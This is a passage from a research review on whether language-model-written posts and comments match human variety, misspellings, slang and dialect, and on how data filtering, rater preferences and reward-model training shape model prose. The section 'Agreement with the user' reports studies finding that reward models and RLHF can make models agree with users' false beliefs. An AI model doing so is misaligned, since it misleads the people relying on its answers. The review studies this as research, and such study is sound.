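- dispersion is how much the comments in one set differ from one another;
- coverage is the share of the patterns in the human comments that also occur in the model's set;
- alignment is how closely the proportions in the model's set match the human ones.

Dispersion measures variety across texts. Coverage and alignment show whether that variety is of the same kind as people's. Suppose 70 of 100 human comments on a film trailer praise the film, 20 discuss the music and 10 joke about a character. A set of model-written comments with about 33 of each kind would have high dispersion and full coverage but poor alignment. A set containing only praise would have low dispersion and 70% coverage, because Tripto and colleagues weight each group by its size.

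For differences in meaning, they computed dispersion from embeddings. If X is a set of N comments and s(cᵢ, cⱼ) is the cosine similarity of two of them, then

D(X) = (1 / (N × (N − 1))) × Σ [1 − max(0, s(cᵢ, cⱼ))]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different comments. The formula treats negative similarities as zero, so a pair cannot score more than 1. If three comments have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their differences are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the dispersion of the set is 0.7.

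| Source of the comments | Dispersion in meaning |
|---|---|
| People | 0.65 |
| Several models, given aspects | 0.62 |
| One model, given aspects | 0.61 |
| Several models | 0.59 |
| One model, varied sampling settings | 0.57 |
| One model | 0.56 |

The order was the same for news, pop culture and technology. The gap of 0.09 between people and a single model is more than twice the standard deviation between videos, which was 0.03 for human comments and 0.04 for the model's. The model's comments matched the human ones in length, so wordiness can't explain their greater similarity, as it might in the drone survey.

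### Giving the model something to talk about

The "aspects" in the table are short descriptions of what commenters discuss and how. For the trailer of a film built around Bruce Springsteen's songs, the aspects included excited fan reactions, personal memories of the music, and South Asian and working-class identity. When the prompt included these descriptions, comments from a single model varied more than comments from several models prompted without them.

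Coverage improved even more. Tripto and colleagues grouped the human comments on each video by meaning and counted a group as covered if at least one model comment fell into it. One model's coverage of the human comments rose from 73% without aspects to 92% with them. This test is lenient because a single model comment can cover a large group. A stricter test required a close counterpart to each human comment. Even with aspects, one model produced a counterpart for only 38% of the human comments, up from 23% without them.

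The researchers had extracted the aspects from the human comments on the same video and prompted the models to base their comments on that summary, so a rise in coverage is hardly surprising.

A further test addressed this problem using newer videos, published between November 2025 and early January 2026. GPT-5.2 guessed the likely aspects from each video's description, without seeing any comments. With these guesses, several models reached a dispersion of 0.60 to 0.64, depending on the subject, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 without aspects and 0.63 to 0.65 for people. On pop culture, they matched people exactly. A model can therefore produce a more varied set of comments if a separate step first decides what the different commenters will talk about. Some of the human comments from this period may be AI-written, which would make people's variety easier to match.

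### More randomness and more models

Tripto and colleagues tried different sampling settings and gained only 0.01 in dispersion. They conclude that greater randomness alone is not enough to make a model less repetitive.

Their test does not quite support that conclusion. They mainly varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable as it rises. The standard runs used a temperature of 1, while the varied runs used 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1 and often restricted the choice to the most likely words. The varied runs were therefore never more random than the standard ones, and were usually less random. Unsurprisingly, their comments repeated more phrases, with a repetition score of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for the standard runs and 0.07 for people. The researchers did not test temperatures above 1, which might have increased variety but possibly made the comments less coherent.

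Mixing models helped a little more, and a short calculation shows why the benefit is limited. Let d be the average difference between two comments by the same model and e the average difference between two comments by different models. If K models contribute equally, two randomly chosen comments come from the same model with probability 1/K. The general formula that Tripto and colleagues derive for mixtures then simplifies to

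D = (1/K) × d + (1 − 1/K) × e

Each video had comments from about 15 models. Given a dispersion of d = 0.56 within one model and D = 0.59 across all of them, the average distance between comments by different models, e, is about 0.592, only slightly more than between comments by the same model. Two models would give a dispersion of 0.576 and five would give 0.586. Adding more similar models would never raise it above 0.592, well below the human figure of 0.65.

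This fits Tripto and colleagues' observation that variety rose sharply at first and then levelled off as they added models one by one. Models from the same developer were more alike than models from different developers, so a researcher with a limited budget would do better to choose models from several developers than several from the same one.

### Small samples and large ones

The researchers also measured how variety changed as they added more comments per video, using an average of their measures. In small sets, the models' comments were at least as varied as people's, especially when the researchers used several models or supplied aspects. As the sets grew, scores fell for both people and models, but faster for models.

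Some of the decline would happen whoever wrote the comments, because words and phrases recur more often as a set grows. The average difference between pairs does not automatically fall as comments are added, so the decline probably comes mostly from the measures of wording. The decline is steeper for the models, which suggests that they run out of new content sooner, as the chatbot did in the invented drone survey.

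A human reader is likely to miss this lack of variety in a small sample, where models do well. Tripto and colleagues showed raters ten comments per set for each of 30 videos. The raters scored the comments from several models with aspects close to the human ones for diversity, though they found the human comments more natural and authentic. The top of a comment section may therefore show a lively mix of opinions, but a researcher who generates 300 comments for a simulation gets a much less varied set.

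### Doubts about the human comments

The team removed spam, very long comments and those with a toxicity score above 0.95 from the human YouTube comments, then favoured recent comments with many likes and replies. The toxicity filter removed only extreme abuse, so ordinary insults could remain, but unpopular and eccentric comments were less likely to be among the top few hundred. This selection probably made the human comments more alike, so the true gap in variety is likely to be wider.

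People had an advantage in variety, however, because they had watched the videos, while the models had only read summaries. No model could have joked about the presenter's shirt, for example. The researchers chose subjects that depend less on images and filtered out some comments that referred heavily to the video, but they can't have removed this advantage completely.

Meaning is also only one kind of variety. The study examined tone and style with classifiers for features such as sentiment, emotion, humour and sarcasm. For each feature, it measured the chance that two randomly chosen comments fall into different categories:

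D = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of comments in category k. People scored 0.86 on average, a single model 0.83, and several models without aspects 0.87. Tripto and colleagues write in their main text that human comments had the highest dispersion on every kind of feature, but their detailed results show this small exception.

The exception doesn't mean the mixed models are more lifelike, because the formula gives higher scores to even spreads, and people's reactions are often uneven. If 80% of comments on a video are angry and 20% are joyful, the score is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. A set of model-written comments split equally between anger and joy would score 0.5, although it would badly misrepresent the audience.

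### Rich vocabulary in narrow sets

Word-level studies seem to contradict the finding that model text is less varied. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) asked 240 people and four ChatGPT models whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge, to be answered in an essay. Each model wrote 30 essays. The models scored higher than the people on all six measures of word variety.

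Two of the six measures, essay length and the number of different words, depend on how much someone writes. The models' essays averaged between 350 and 543 words, while the human groups averaged between 266 and 287. But the models also scored higher on the measures that don't depend on length. In a stretch of 50 words, people used about 38 different words, GPT-3.5 used 41 and o4-mini used 45. Newer models differed more from people than older ones did. Among the human writers, neither education nor having English as a first language made a measurable difference.

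Guo and colleagues found the opposite in early 2023, when ChatGPT used fewer different words than people. One possible reason is that the model was older. Kendro and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, with older models often having a narrower vocabulary than people and newer ones a wider one.

The two studies also counted over different amounts of text, since Guo and colleagues pooled all the answers and Kendro and colleagues measured each essay separately. Suppose 30 model essays all use the same vocabulary of 200 words, while 30 people each use only 130 different words, many of which no one else uses. Each model essay would have a larger vocabulary than any human essay, but the human essays together could contain several times as many different words. Similarly, every drone answer can contain four themes even when there are only four themes in total.

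A text can also use varied words but repeat the same structures. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, tested this with gzip, a file compression program. It shortens a text by replacing repeated sequences, so a text with many recurring patterns shrinks more. When people and models continued the same passages, the GPT-4o models used a comparatively wide vocabulary, but their texts still compressed further than human ones. A writer who reuses the same sentence pattern with new nouns and adjectives would produce a similar result.

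The difference depends on length and setting. Hadad and colleagues also compared 20,000 posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, with 20,000 Reddit posts written before 2018. The Moltbook posts had a higher share of unique words but compressed about as well as the Reddit posts. Shorter Moltbook posts were slightly less regular than Reddit posts, and this gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. Short social media posts may offer too little text for the recurring patterns to show.

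### Topics across whole collections

Whole collections of texts written by people mostly cover more topics than collections generated by models. In *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku imitate two collections of real posts. One was about the 2022 US midterm elections, and the other came from Dutch influencers. The models received nine real posts at a time and wrote five new ones. A program then grouped the posts by topic and looked for topics shared by the real and generated collections.

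In the influencer posts, all three models produced considerably fewer topics of their own than the real collection had. In the election posts, each model missed about 30 topics that real users had discussed, although GPT-4o introduced more new topics than the other two. The program counted only topics with at least ten posts, so it left out subjects that only a few people raised and probably understated the variety of the human collections.

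On Moltbook, the loss of variety extends to whole communities. Reddit's forums contain varied posts and differ clearly from one another. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that posts within a Moltbook community were more alike and that the communities were harder to tell apart. Some of these differences from Reddit grew over time.

Community names on Moltbook are a poor guide to content. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), AI and technology was the leading topic in 79.7% of communities, including those called "philosophy" and "security", and the travel community had no posts about travel. Of the communities with at least ten posts, 92.5% had no clear focus. This is compatible with the finding that posts within a community are alike, because posts on many topics can still be uniform if they all approach their topics in the same way, for instance by relating them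 to being an AI.

Moltbook is weaker evidence than the YouTube comments because nobody asked its agents to write like Reddit users, and agents on a site for AI agents have a reason to discuss AI. Technical details also influenced where they posted. One community, "general", held 63.4% of all posts, and *Form Without Function* attributes this to the agents' instruction files, where every code example posted to "general".

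### Which claim about variety survives

The evidence suggests that the model replies on X were "topically diverse" in the narrower sense that each reply touched on more topics. The drone survey shows this pattern directly, and longer replies could have produced it on X too. It is still unclear whether models also name more topics than people do in texts of equal length.

In the best-matched comparison, one model's comments on a YouTube video were more alike than people's, even at the same length, so a set of model texts doesn't necessarily span more than a set of human ones. Using several models and supplying a list of aspects narrowed the gap, and in small samples could close it.

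The difference matters even when only some of the texts come from a model. If a researcher unknowingly mixed the eight human answers and eight model answers from the invented drone survey, deletion would appear in nine of the 16 answers (56%), although only one of the eight people had asked for it. Support for a ban on selling the data, which the model never mentions, would fall from 12.5% to 6%. The researcher would report broad agreement on four demands that no two people in the survey had shared.

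## Spelling mistakes and slang in generated posts

Münker and colleagues suggested that model replies on X lack people's natural errors, but did not count any. *When Detection Fails* counted them. The study collected 11,000 tweets on 11 controversial subjects, such as abortion and Brexit, all written before March 2022, when few people could have used a chatbot to write them. GPT-4o summarised each tweet's topic and stance, and four models then wrote a tweet "in casual, social media style" from the summary alone, so they could not copy the original spelling. The study also repeated the test after fine-tuning each model on up to 2,000 other tweets.

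### Fewer misspellings, but a weak clue

The researchers measured misspellings with pyspellchecker, a program that flags words missing from its dictionary, and they describe the result as "typos/nonstandard spellings". The program would flag "definately", but probably also "lol" and an unusual surname. It would miss "their" in place of "there", because both are in the dictionary.

| Author | Average score | Average after fine-tuning | Effect size | Effect size after fine-tuning |
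|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.017 | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.0084 | 0.019 | −0.053 | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0063 | 0.016 | −0.089 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0094 | 0.015 | 0.002 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0085 | 0.014 | −0.012 | −0.020 |

Judging by its size, the score is probably the share of words flagged. If so, people had about one flagged word in 60, and the unadapted GPT-4o-mini had about one in 160. Fine-tuning brought all four models close to the human average.

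The effect size compares single tweets. If one model tweet and one human tweet are drawn at random, then

R = P(model tweet scores higher) − P(human tweet scores higher)

When human tweets were compared with GPT-4o-mini's, the human tweet had the higher misspelling score 8.9 percentage points more often than the model's did. The study treats effect sizes between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect, and this difference falls within that range. The effect size for emojis was 0.94, meaning that the model's tweet had the higher emoji score in almost every comparison.

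The average can fall by more than half while the effect size stays small because many short tweets contain no flagged word, so many pairs tie. If 35% of human tweets and 26% of model tweets contain one mistake of equal weight, R is −0.09. A reader who assumed that every tweet with a mistake was written by a human would be right about only 57% of them.

The unadapted models' tweets averaged between 210 and 270 characters, compared with 140 for people, and longer tweets are more likely to contain at least one flagged word. This may be why the Llama models' effect sizes are close to zero even though their average scores are only about half the human average. Misspellings are therefore weak evidence of who wrote a single tweet, but the lower average would be much easier to see across several hundred posts from one account.

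### Slang, swearing and dropped apostrophes

The researchers expected the models to use less internet slang, such as "lmao" or "irl", than people do. The two GPT models did, but the Llama models used more. Llama 3 8B also used different slang, often writing "ppl" and "omg", while people wrote "lol" and "u". A simulated forum could therefore contain the right amount of slang and still sound wrong to its regular users.

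People also drop apostrophes, as in "I cant believe it". The software did not recognise "cant" as a contraction, which is partly why the unadapted models seemed to use more contractions than people. Software that misses such spellings can make informal writing look more formal than it is.

Swearing appeared in about 3.5% of the human tweets and almost none of the unadapted models' tweets. After fine-tuning, the models' tweets contained swearing about as often as the human tweets. The tweets used to train the GPT models had been mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter, so a small amount of ordinary social media text was enough to cause this change.

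### What readers notice

*The Collective Turing Test* (November 2025) tested whether people can tell a generated discussion from a real one. The researchers took Reddit posts from December 2023 with their first comments, then had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite the discussion comment by comment. Each generated comment kept the original's place in the thread and approximate length. Participants saw the two versions side by side, each with one to 16 comments, and tried to pick the human one.

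Across 1,205 judgements, 203 participants mistook the generated discussion for the human one 39% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. Participants were right more often when the generated discussion came from GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Llama (56%).

Afterwards, participants explained in their own words how they had recognised the generated discussions. The researchers classified only the answers of the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. According to their table, 21.1% of these answers, or about 12, mentioned missing typos, grammatical mistakes or slang. Formality came up in 49.1%. (The running text assigns the 21.1% to formality instead, but the researchers' discussion of overly formal comments fits the table better.)

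Twelve answers are weak evidence, and selecting the best participants makes them less reliable than they seem. Each person judged about six pairs. If everyone had had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 50 of the 203 would still have reached the 80% mark by luck. Many of the 58 who did may have had no special insight into how to recognise the generated posts.

The prompt also told both models to "Include some typos" and leave out many full stops. The complaints about missing typos and slang suggest that the models followed this instruction too rarely or unconvincingly, but the study did not count the typos in either version.

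In *When Detection Fails*, people who judged single tweets named proper grammar as a sign of AI. They classified 61.2% of the tweets correctly when the model was an unadapted GPT-4o and 53.9% when it was fine-tuned. A reader who relies on correct spelling will misjudge text from a model that has learned to misspell and from a person who writes carefully.

### Chatbot users, customers and callers

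Other settings show larger gaps. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based grammar checker on about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and on simulated users pursuing the same tasks. Real users had an error rate of 9.17 on the study's scale. Users simulated by GPT-4o-mini scored between 2.06 and 2.95, depending on the persona, and those simulated by Gemma 3 scored about 2.0. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, scored 10.77.

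GPT-5.2 was the exception among the prompted models, scoring 6.52 to 9.91. Its messages were also far longer than people's, and a rule-based checker can flag unusual formatting as well as mistakes, so this score may not reflect the kinds of mistakes people make. Still, prompted assistants do not always have low error rates.

Human judges of simulated customers put much more weight on missing imperfections than the Reddit readers did. In *TRACER*, by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), annotators flagged 93.8% to 98.8% of the conversations from three prompted models as lacking human imperfection, and at most 14% as too polite. They flagged 12.2% of conversations for missing imperfection when the model was fine-tuned on real customer messages, and further training lowered this to 3.0%. The category covers fillers, unfinished messages and casual punctuation as well as typos, so the high rates cannot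 be attributed to correct spelling alone.

Spoken language has its own slips, which linguists call disfluencies, such as fillers like "um", repeated words, and false starts like the one in *DRIVE* (2025), "We could—actually, let's try the other route." In *Prompts versus Rules* (2026), Wang, Khasanova and colleagues had three models write the lines of simulated telephone callers. Without instructions about disfluencies, the models produced at most 0.55 fillers per 1,000 words. When the prompt asked for disfluencies in most sentences, they produced between 35 and 75.

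GPT-4o-mini placed about two thirds of its fillers on the first word of a turn, then continued fluently. Gemini 3 Pro did so with more than half, but GPT-5 with only 18 to 38%. Longer self-corrections never appeared, although the prompt had asked for false starts. Wang and colleagues had no recordings of people to compare with, but they cite linguistic research that found speakers also hesitate in the middle of a clause, when they are searching for a word.

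*DuplexGen* (2026) had a model rewrite written dialogues as speech and compared them with Switchboard, a collection of real telephone conversations. The simulated users used fillers about as often as people did, but repeated words less often. Models can evidently produce slips on request, but matching the human rate of one kind does not mean matching the rates of others.

### How sampling removes rare spellings

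The misspelling "definately" occurs many times in a model's training text, so the model gives it some probability. Two common settings make it less likely to appear in generated posts.

The first is temperature, T. If the model gives word i a probability pᵢ, the program changes it to

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the word probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature makes likely words more probable and unlikely ones less so. The second setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words, as many as are needed for their probabilities to add up to at least p, and the program chooses among them.

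Münker and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The table applies these settings to an invented example with four possible words. Real models often build a word from several pieces, but the principle is the same.

| Word | Model's probability | At temperature 0.6 | After top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| definitely | 0.90 | 0.987 | 1 |
| definately | 0.04 | 0.0055 | 0 |
| def | 0.04 | 0.0055 | 0 |
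| defo | 0.02 | 0.0017 | 0 |

The temperature reduces the misspelling from one use in 25 to about one in 180, and the top-p cut-off removes it entirely, along with "def" and "defo", which are slang rather than mistakes.

Here the cut-off alone would have been enough to leave only "definitely", which starts at exactly 0.90. But suppose the model gave "definitely" 0.85, the misspelling 0.07, "def" 0.05 and "defo" 0.03. The cut-off alone would then keep the misspelling, because it takes the first two words to reach 0.9. At a temperature of 0.6, "definitely" rises to 0.97 and is again the only word left after the cut-off.

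Under these settings, a model can produce a misspelling only where its confidence in the correct form is fairly low. But people often mistype easy words, such as "the" as "teh", and a model's confidence is highest for those words.

Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. At 1.5, the model in the first example would write "definately" 9% of the time, but every other unlikely word would also become more common, including words that make no sense in the sentence. Tripto and colleagues gained little variety from changing the sampling settings, though they never went above 1. Fine-tuning instead raises the probability of the spellings that people actually use and leaves nonsense unlikely.

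### Why random mistakes do not look human

A researcher could instead add mistakes to finished text. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a test of how well speech models cope with disfluency, inserts repetitions at random, as in "What is the ca-ca-capital of France-France?" *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instructs a simulated user to mistype roughly one word in five. That is about 12 times the rate of flagged words in the human tweets, if that rate is a share of words. Both methods can test whether software copes with messy input, but neither reproduces how people make mistakes.

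Human errors depend on the writer and the situation. Someone who believes that "definately" is correct will write it every time. On a phone, autocorrect may insert a correctly spelled but wrong word, while a person at a keyboard is more likely to swap two letters. Writers make more slips when they are angry or in a hurry. Someone writing in a second language may make mistakes that native speakers never would.

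Suppose five users write 20 posts each. Two type in a rush and make one mistake per post, and the other three make none, so the 100 posts contain 40 mistakes. A program that scatters 40 mistakes at random will give each user about eight. The average is correct, but the difference between careful and careless writers is lost, along with any link between haste and mistakes.

Random insertion can also put a slip where no one would make it. Wang and colleagues tested a rule-based program as an alternative to prompting. It spread fillers more evenly through a turn, but it sometimes split phrases that belong together, such as a verb and its object pronoun.

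*SpokenUS* (2026) improves on a fixed number of slips by making disfluency more likely in longer utterances, following research on human speech. This link with length does not show that slips have a cause, because longer sentences would be more likely to contain a slip even if slips were random. If each word had a 5% chance of a slip, a five-word sentence would have a 23% chance of at least one, and a 20-word sentence 64%. *SpokenUS* also cites the more informative finding that people hesitate more when a sentence is hard to plan or a word is hard to find.

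The human error rate is changing too, because spell-checkers and AI editing tools remove mistakes before anyone sees them. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) uses the number of typos in reviews of research papers as an indirect sign of AI use, but warns that a drop could also come from spell-checking. A simulation set in 2026 should therefore not aim for the error rate of tweets from 2016.

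### Dialect is not error

Spelling and grammar checkers cannot distinguish dialect from mistakes. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is working now. Speakers follow this rule consistently, but a grammar checker for standard English may flag both sentences. A model's low error score could therefore mean that it makes few mistakes, avoids dialect, or both. Reward models may score standard English higher during training, and sampling can then remove dialect forms in the same way as misspellings.

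Leaving out dialect has different consequences from leaving out typos. In *Lost in Simulation*, software agents handling customers' requests sometimes chose the correct action but got its details wrong. The rate of this error was 32.2% with simulated users and ranged from 23.2% to 45.8% across groups of real users, with the highest rate among speakers of African American English. The groups may have differed in other ways, so dialect need not explain the whole gap. But a company that tested its software on simulated customers who write standard English would miss the problem, even if it added random typos to their messages.

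## How training can favour positive and standard prose

A language model that rarely writes insults or misspellings such as "definately" learned this in training. The training text, the preference data and the reward model could each make its writing more cheerful or more correct, but researchers have tested some of these influences much more thoroughly than others.

### Filtering the training text

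Before training a base model on web pages, developers usually discard those that a program rates as toxic or low in quality, such as spam. For example, if 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile and a filter removes 80 of them along with 20 harmless posts, 20 of the remaining 900 are hostile, so their share falls from 10% to 2.2%.

The 20 harmless posts also matter if they have something in common, such as a dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which toxicity detectors were more likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in African American Language (also called African American English). A filter built on such a detector would remove ordinary posts in the dialect along with the abuse. A quality filter that uses edited prose as its standard could also remove posts with slang and misspellings.

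Some of the positivity seems to arise before post-training. The base models that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested wrote more joyful news than journalists did. Filtering the training data may have contributed, but so may the positive lean of human vocabulary or the models' lack of context. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without a filter to isolate its effect.

### What raters prefer

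Developers intend part of an assistant's manner. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers write guidelines, often based on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which the people who compare answers then interpret. Such guidelines describe a good assistant, not a typical person, so an accurate imitation of a furious customer could easily break them.

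Bian and colleagues checked whether positive answers were preferred in two datasets: PRISM, where people rated the answers, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. In both, the preferred answers had higher sentiment scores than the others and were closer in meaning to the prompt. Both gaps were larger in PRISM. These preferences could help explain why the simulated chatrooms were so cheerful and repetitive, although Bian and colleagues describe the link as correlational.

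The study compared the average of all preferred answers with the average of all the others. In PRISM, these groups contained 97,108 and 39,634 answers, so the answers can't have been matched one to one. If people asking about recipes were happier with their answers than people asking about wars, the preferred group would look more positive even if tone didn't influence anyone's choice.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found almost no link between an answer's tone and whether raters preferred it. They studied HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 pairs of answers published by Anthropic. The correlation with preference was about 0.017 for sentiment and about −0.007 for polite phrases. Preferred and rejected answers were also about equally close to the prompt.

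These results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.017 means the preferred answers were more positive by about 0.03 standard deviations. In a collection as large as PRISM, even a difference that small would be significant in the test Bian and colleagues used.

Oprea and Bâra may also have understated the difference in tone. The answers they describe average about 950 characters, far longer than the final replies in their printed examples, so they may have measured whole conversations. The two conversations in each pair are identical except for the last reply, and this shared text would hide most of any difference in tone.

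One of their examples shows why a sentiment score can fail to reflect what raters want. A user writes that they feel much better when they get drunk. The rejected answer begins by expressing pleasure that the user enjoys drinking. The preferred answer, which suggests deep breaths and mindfulness, is less cheerful but more supportive.

Toxicity was more informative than sentiment. Very toxic answers were more common among the rejected ones. Adding a toxicity score to a classifier that predicted the raters' choices raised its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, from 0.74 to 0.80. If raters mainly reject abuse, their choices would teach a model to avoid angry language without making it more cheerful.

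### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is an item in a model's vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or an emoji. The models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Llama 3 have about 128,000. Because the researchers scored the whole vocabulary, they did not have to guess which words might matter.

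The models ranked different words as greatest. A small Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom.

The researchers then looked up the tokens in AFINN, a list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The models' scores rose with positive sentiment. In eight of the ten models, they rose more steeply among positive words than negative ones, so going from "good" to "superb" would typically change the score more than going from "dreadful" to "bad". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may come from asking raters which answer is better rather than which is worse.

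However, the question asked for something good, so positive words were also the sensible answers. When the researchers asked for the "worst thing ever", negative words scored higher. The slope was then steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models. Whether reward models favour positive words therefore depends on the question.

The reversal was incomplete in the small Gemma-based model. Among the answers of two or three tokens that a search program found, the highest score was 9.4 for "greatest" and 8.3 for "best", but only 4.6 for "worst". Longer answers scored highly when they called the question subjective, especially when it was about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest the model may avoid negative sentiment even where it would be appropriate. This is only one model, and the search may have missed higher-scoring answers.

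They also compared the scores with data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it about 320th on average, out of some 7,500 entries. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The website's users are not a representative sample and saw pictures with the entries, but the comparison suggests that reward models score warm, emotional ideas higher than people do.

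More common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers accounted for sentiment, five models still showed this pattern for the "greatest" question and eight for the "worst" question. Rare slang and misspellings could also score lower, although the study did not test them separately.

One-word answers are weak evidence about the tone of a whole reply. A reward model only scores text, so its effect on a language model also depends on how training uses the scores.

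### From scores to a new model

The standard form of this training seeks the highest possible value of

average reward − β × (distance from the old model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the known solution to this problem. If r is the reward of answer y, its new probability is

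P_new(y) = P_old(y) × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P_old × exp(r / β) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model can answer the post about the parking charge in three ways. The reward model gives the cheerful reply 1 point, the flat one 0.5 and the angry one 0, and β is 0.5.

| Reply | Old probability | exp(r / β) | Product | New probability |
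|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| Flat | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Angry | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The angry reply falls from 20% of replies to about 4%. With β at 2, it would fall only to 14%. With β at 0.1, more than 99% of replies would be cheerful.

The effect depends only on the ratio of reward to β. A reward model that favoured cheerful text a tenth as strongly would have the same effect if β were also ten times smaller. A weak preference for cheerful text in the data can therefore become a strong one in the finished model when β is small.

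By the same formula, training would make anger more common if the prompt asked for an irritated resident and the reward model scored the angry reply highest. The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training only approaches.

### Agreement with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model based on human judgements.) They derived how much the training changes the share of answers that show any given behaviour. If p is the old share, the change is

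p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) among answers with the behaviour and m₀ the average among the rest. For cheerful replies in the parking example, p is 0.5, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 2.03. The change is 0.25 × 5.36 / 4.71 = 0.28, which is the rise from 0.5 to 0.78.

The term p × (1 − p) is close to zero when a model almost always or almost never shows a behaviour. This kind of training therefore changes a behaviour most easily when the model already shows it some of the time.

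Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake or for correcting it. They used factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 answers of each kind per question. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

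Researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the user more common on questions where the reward model favoured it, and rarer on the others. A model trained with a reward model was also more sycophantic than the corresponding model without that training.

Sycophancy is related to positive tone, but it is not the same thing. Agreeing with a furious user can mean writing a furious reply.

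### Familiar wording and lost variety

The same mathematics can explain why model texts resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters prefer familiar wording, even when it makes the answer no better. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer's wording was. Raters tended to score the more typical answers as more helpful.

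They write the reward as the answer's real quality, q, plus a bonus for typical wording:

r = q + α × log P_old(y)

The estimated weight α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the new probability gives

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. The table shows four invented replies of equal quality, with α and β both set to 0.5, so the exponent is 2.

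| Reply | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| "This is unfair on residents." | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| "Who voted for this?" | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| "Guess I'm walking then." | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| "My nan's scooter had better be exempt." | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Squaring the probabilities raises the chance that two replies are identical from 30% to 39%, although the replies are all equally good. It has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and a low temperature setting would narrow the choice further.

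The measured values of α are better evidence of this effect's direction than of its size, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in other ways. Typical wording may be clearer, for example, which would give raters good reason to prefer it.

Much of the variety seems to remain after training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request. Ordinary requests to name a US state kept producing states such as California and Texas. When asked for several states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities much closer to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

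Other studies also point to post-training, but their findings differ on how consistent its effect is. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when their choices should have been evenly spread, which the study attributes to post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that instruction tuning on example answers preserves variety, while training on preferences reduces it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can make a model too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

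### Lists, flattery and dialect

A preference for one feature of an answer is easier to prove when the rest of the answer stays the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, such as flattery or the use of lists. They then had the model rewrite the result without that feature, so that both versions were rewrites by the same model. Four reward models scored the pairs, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature.

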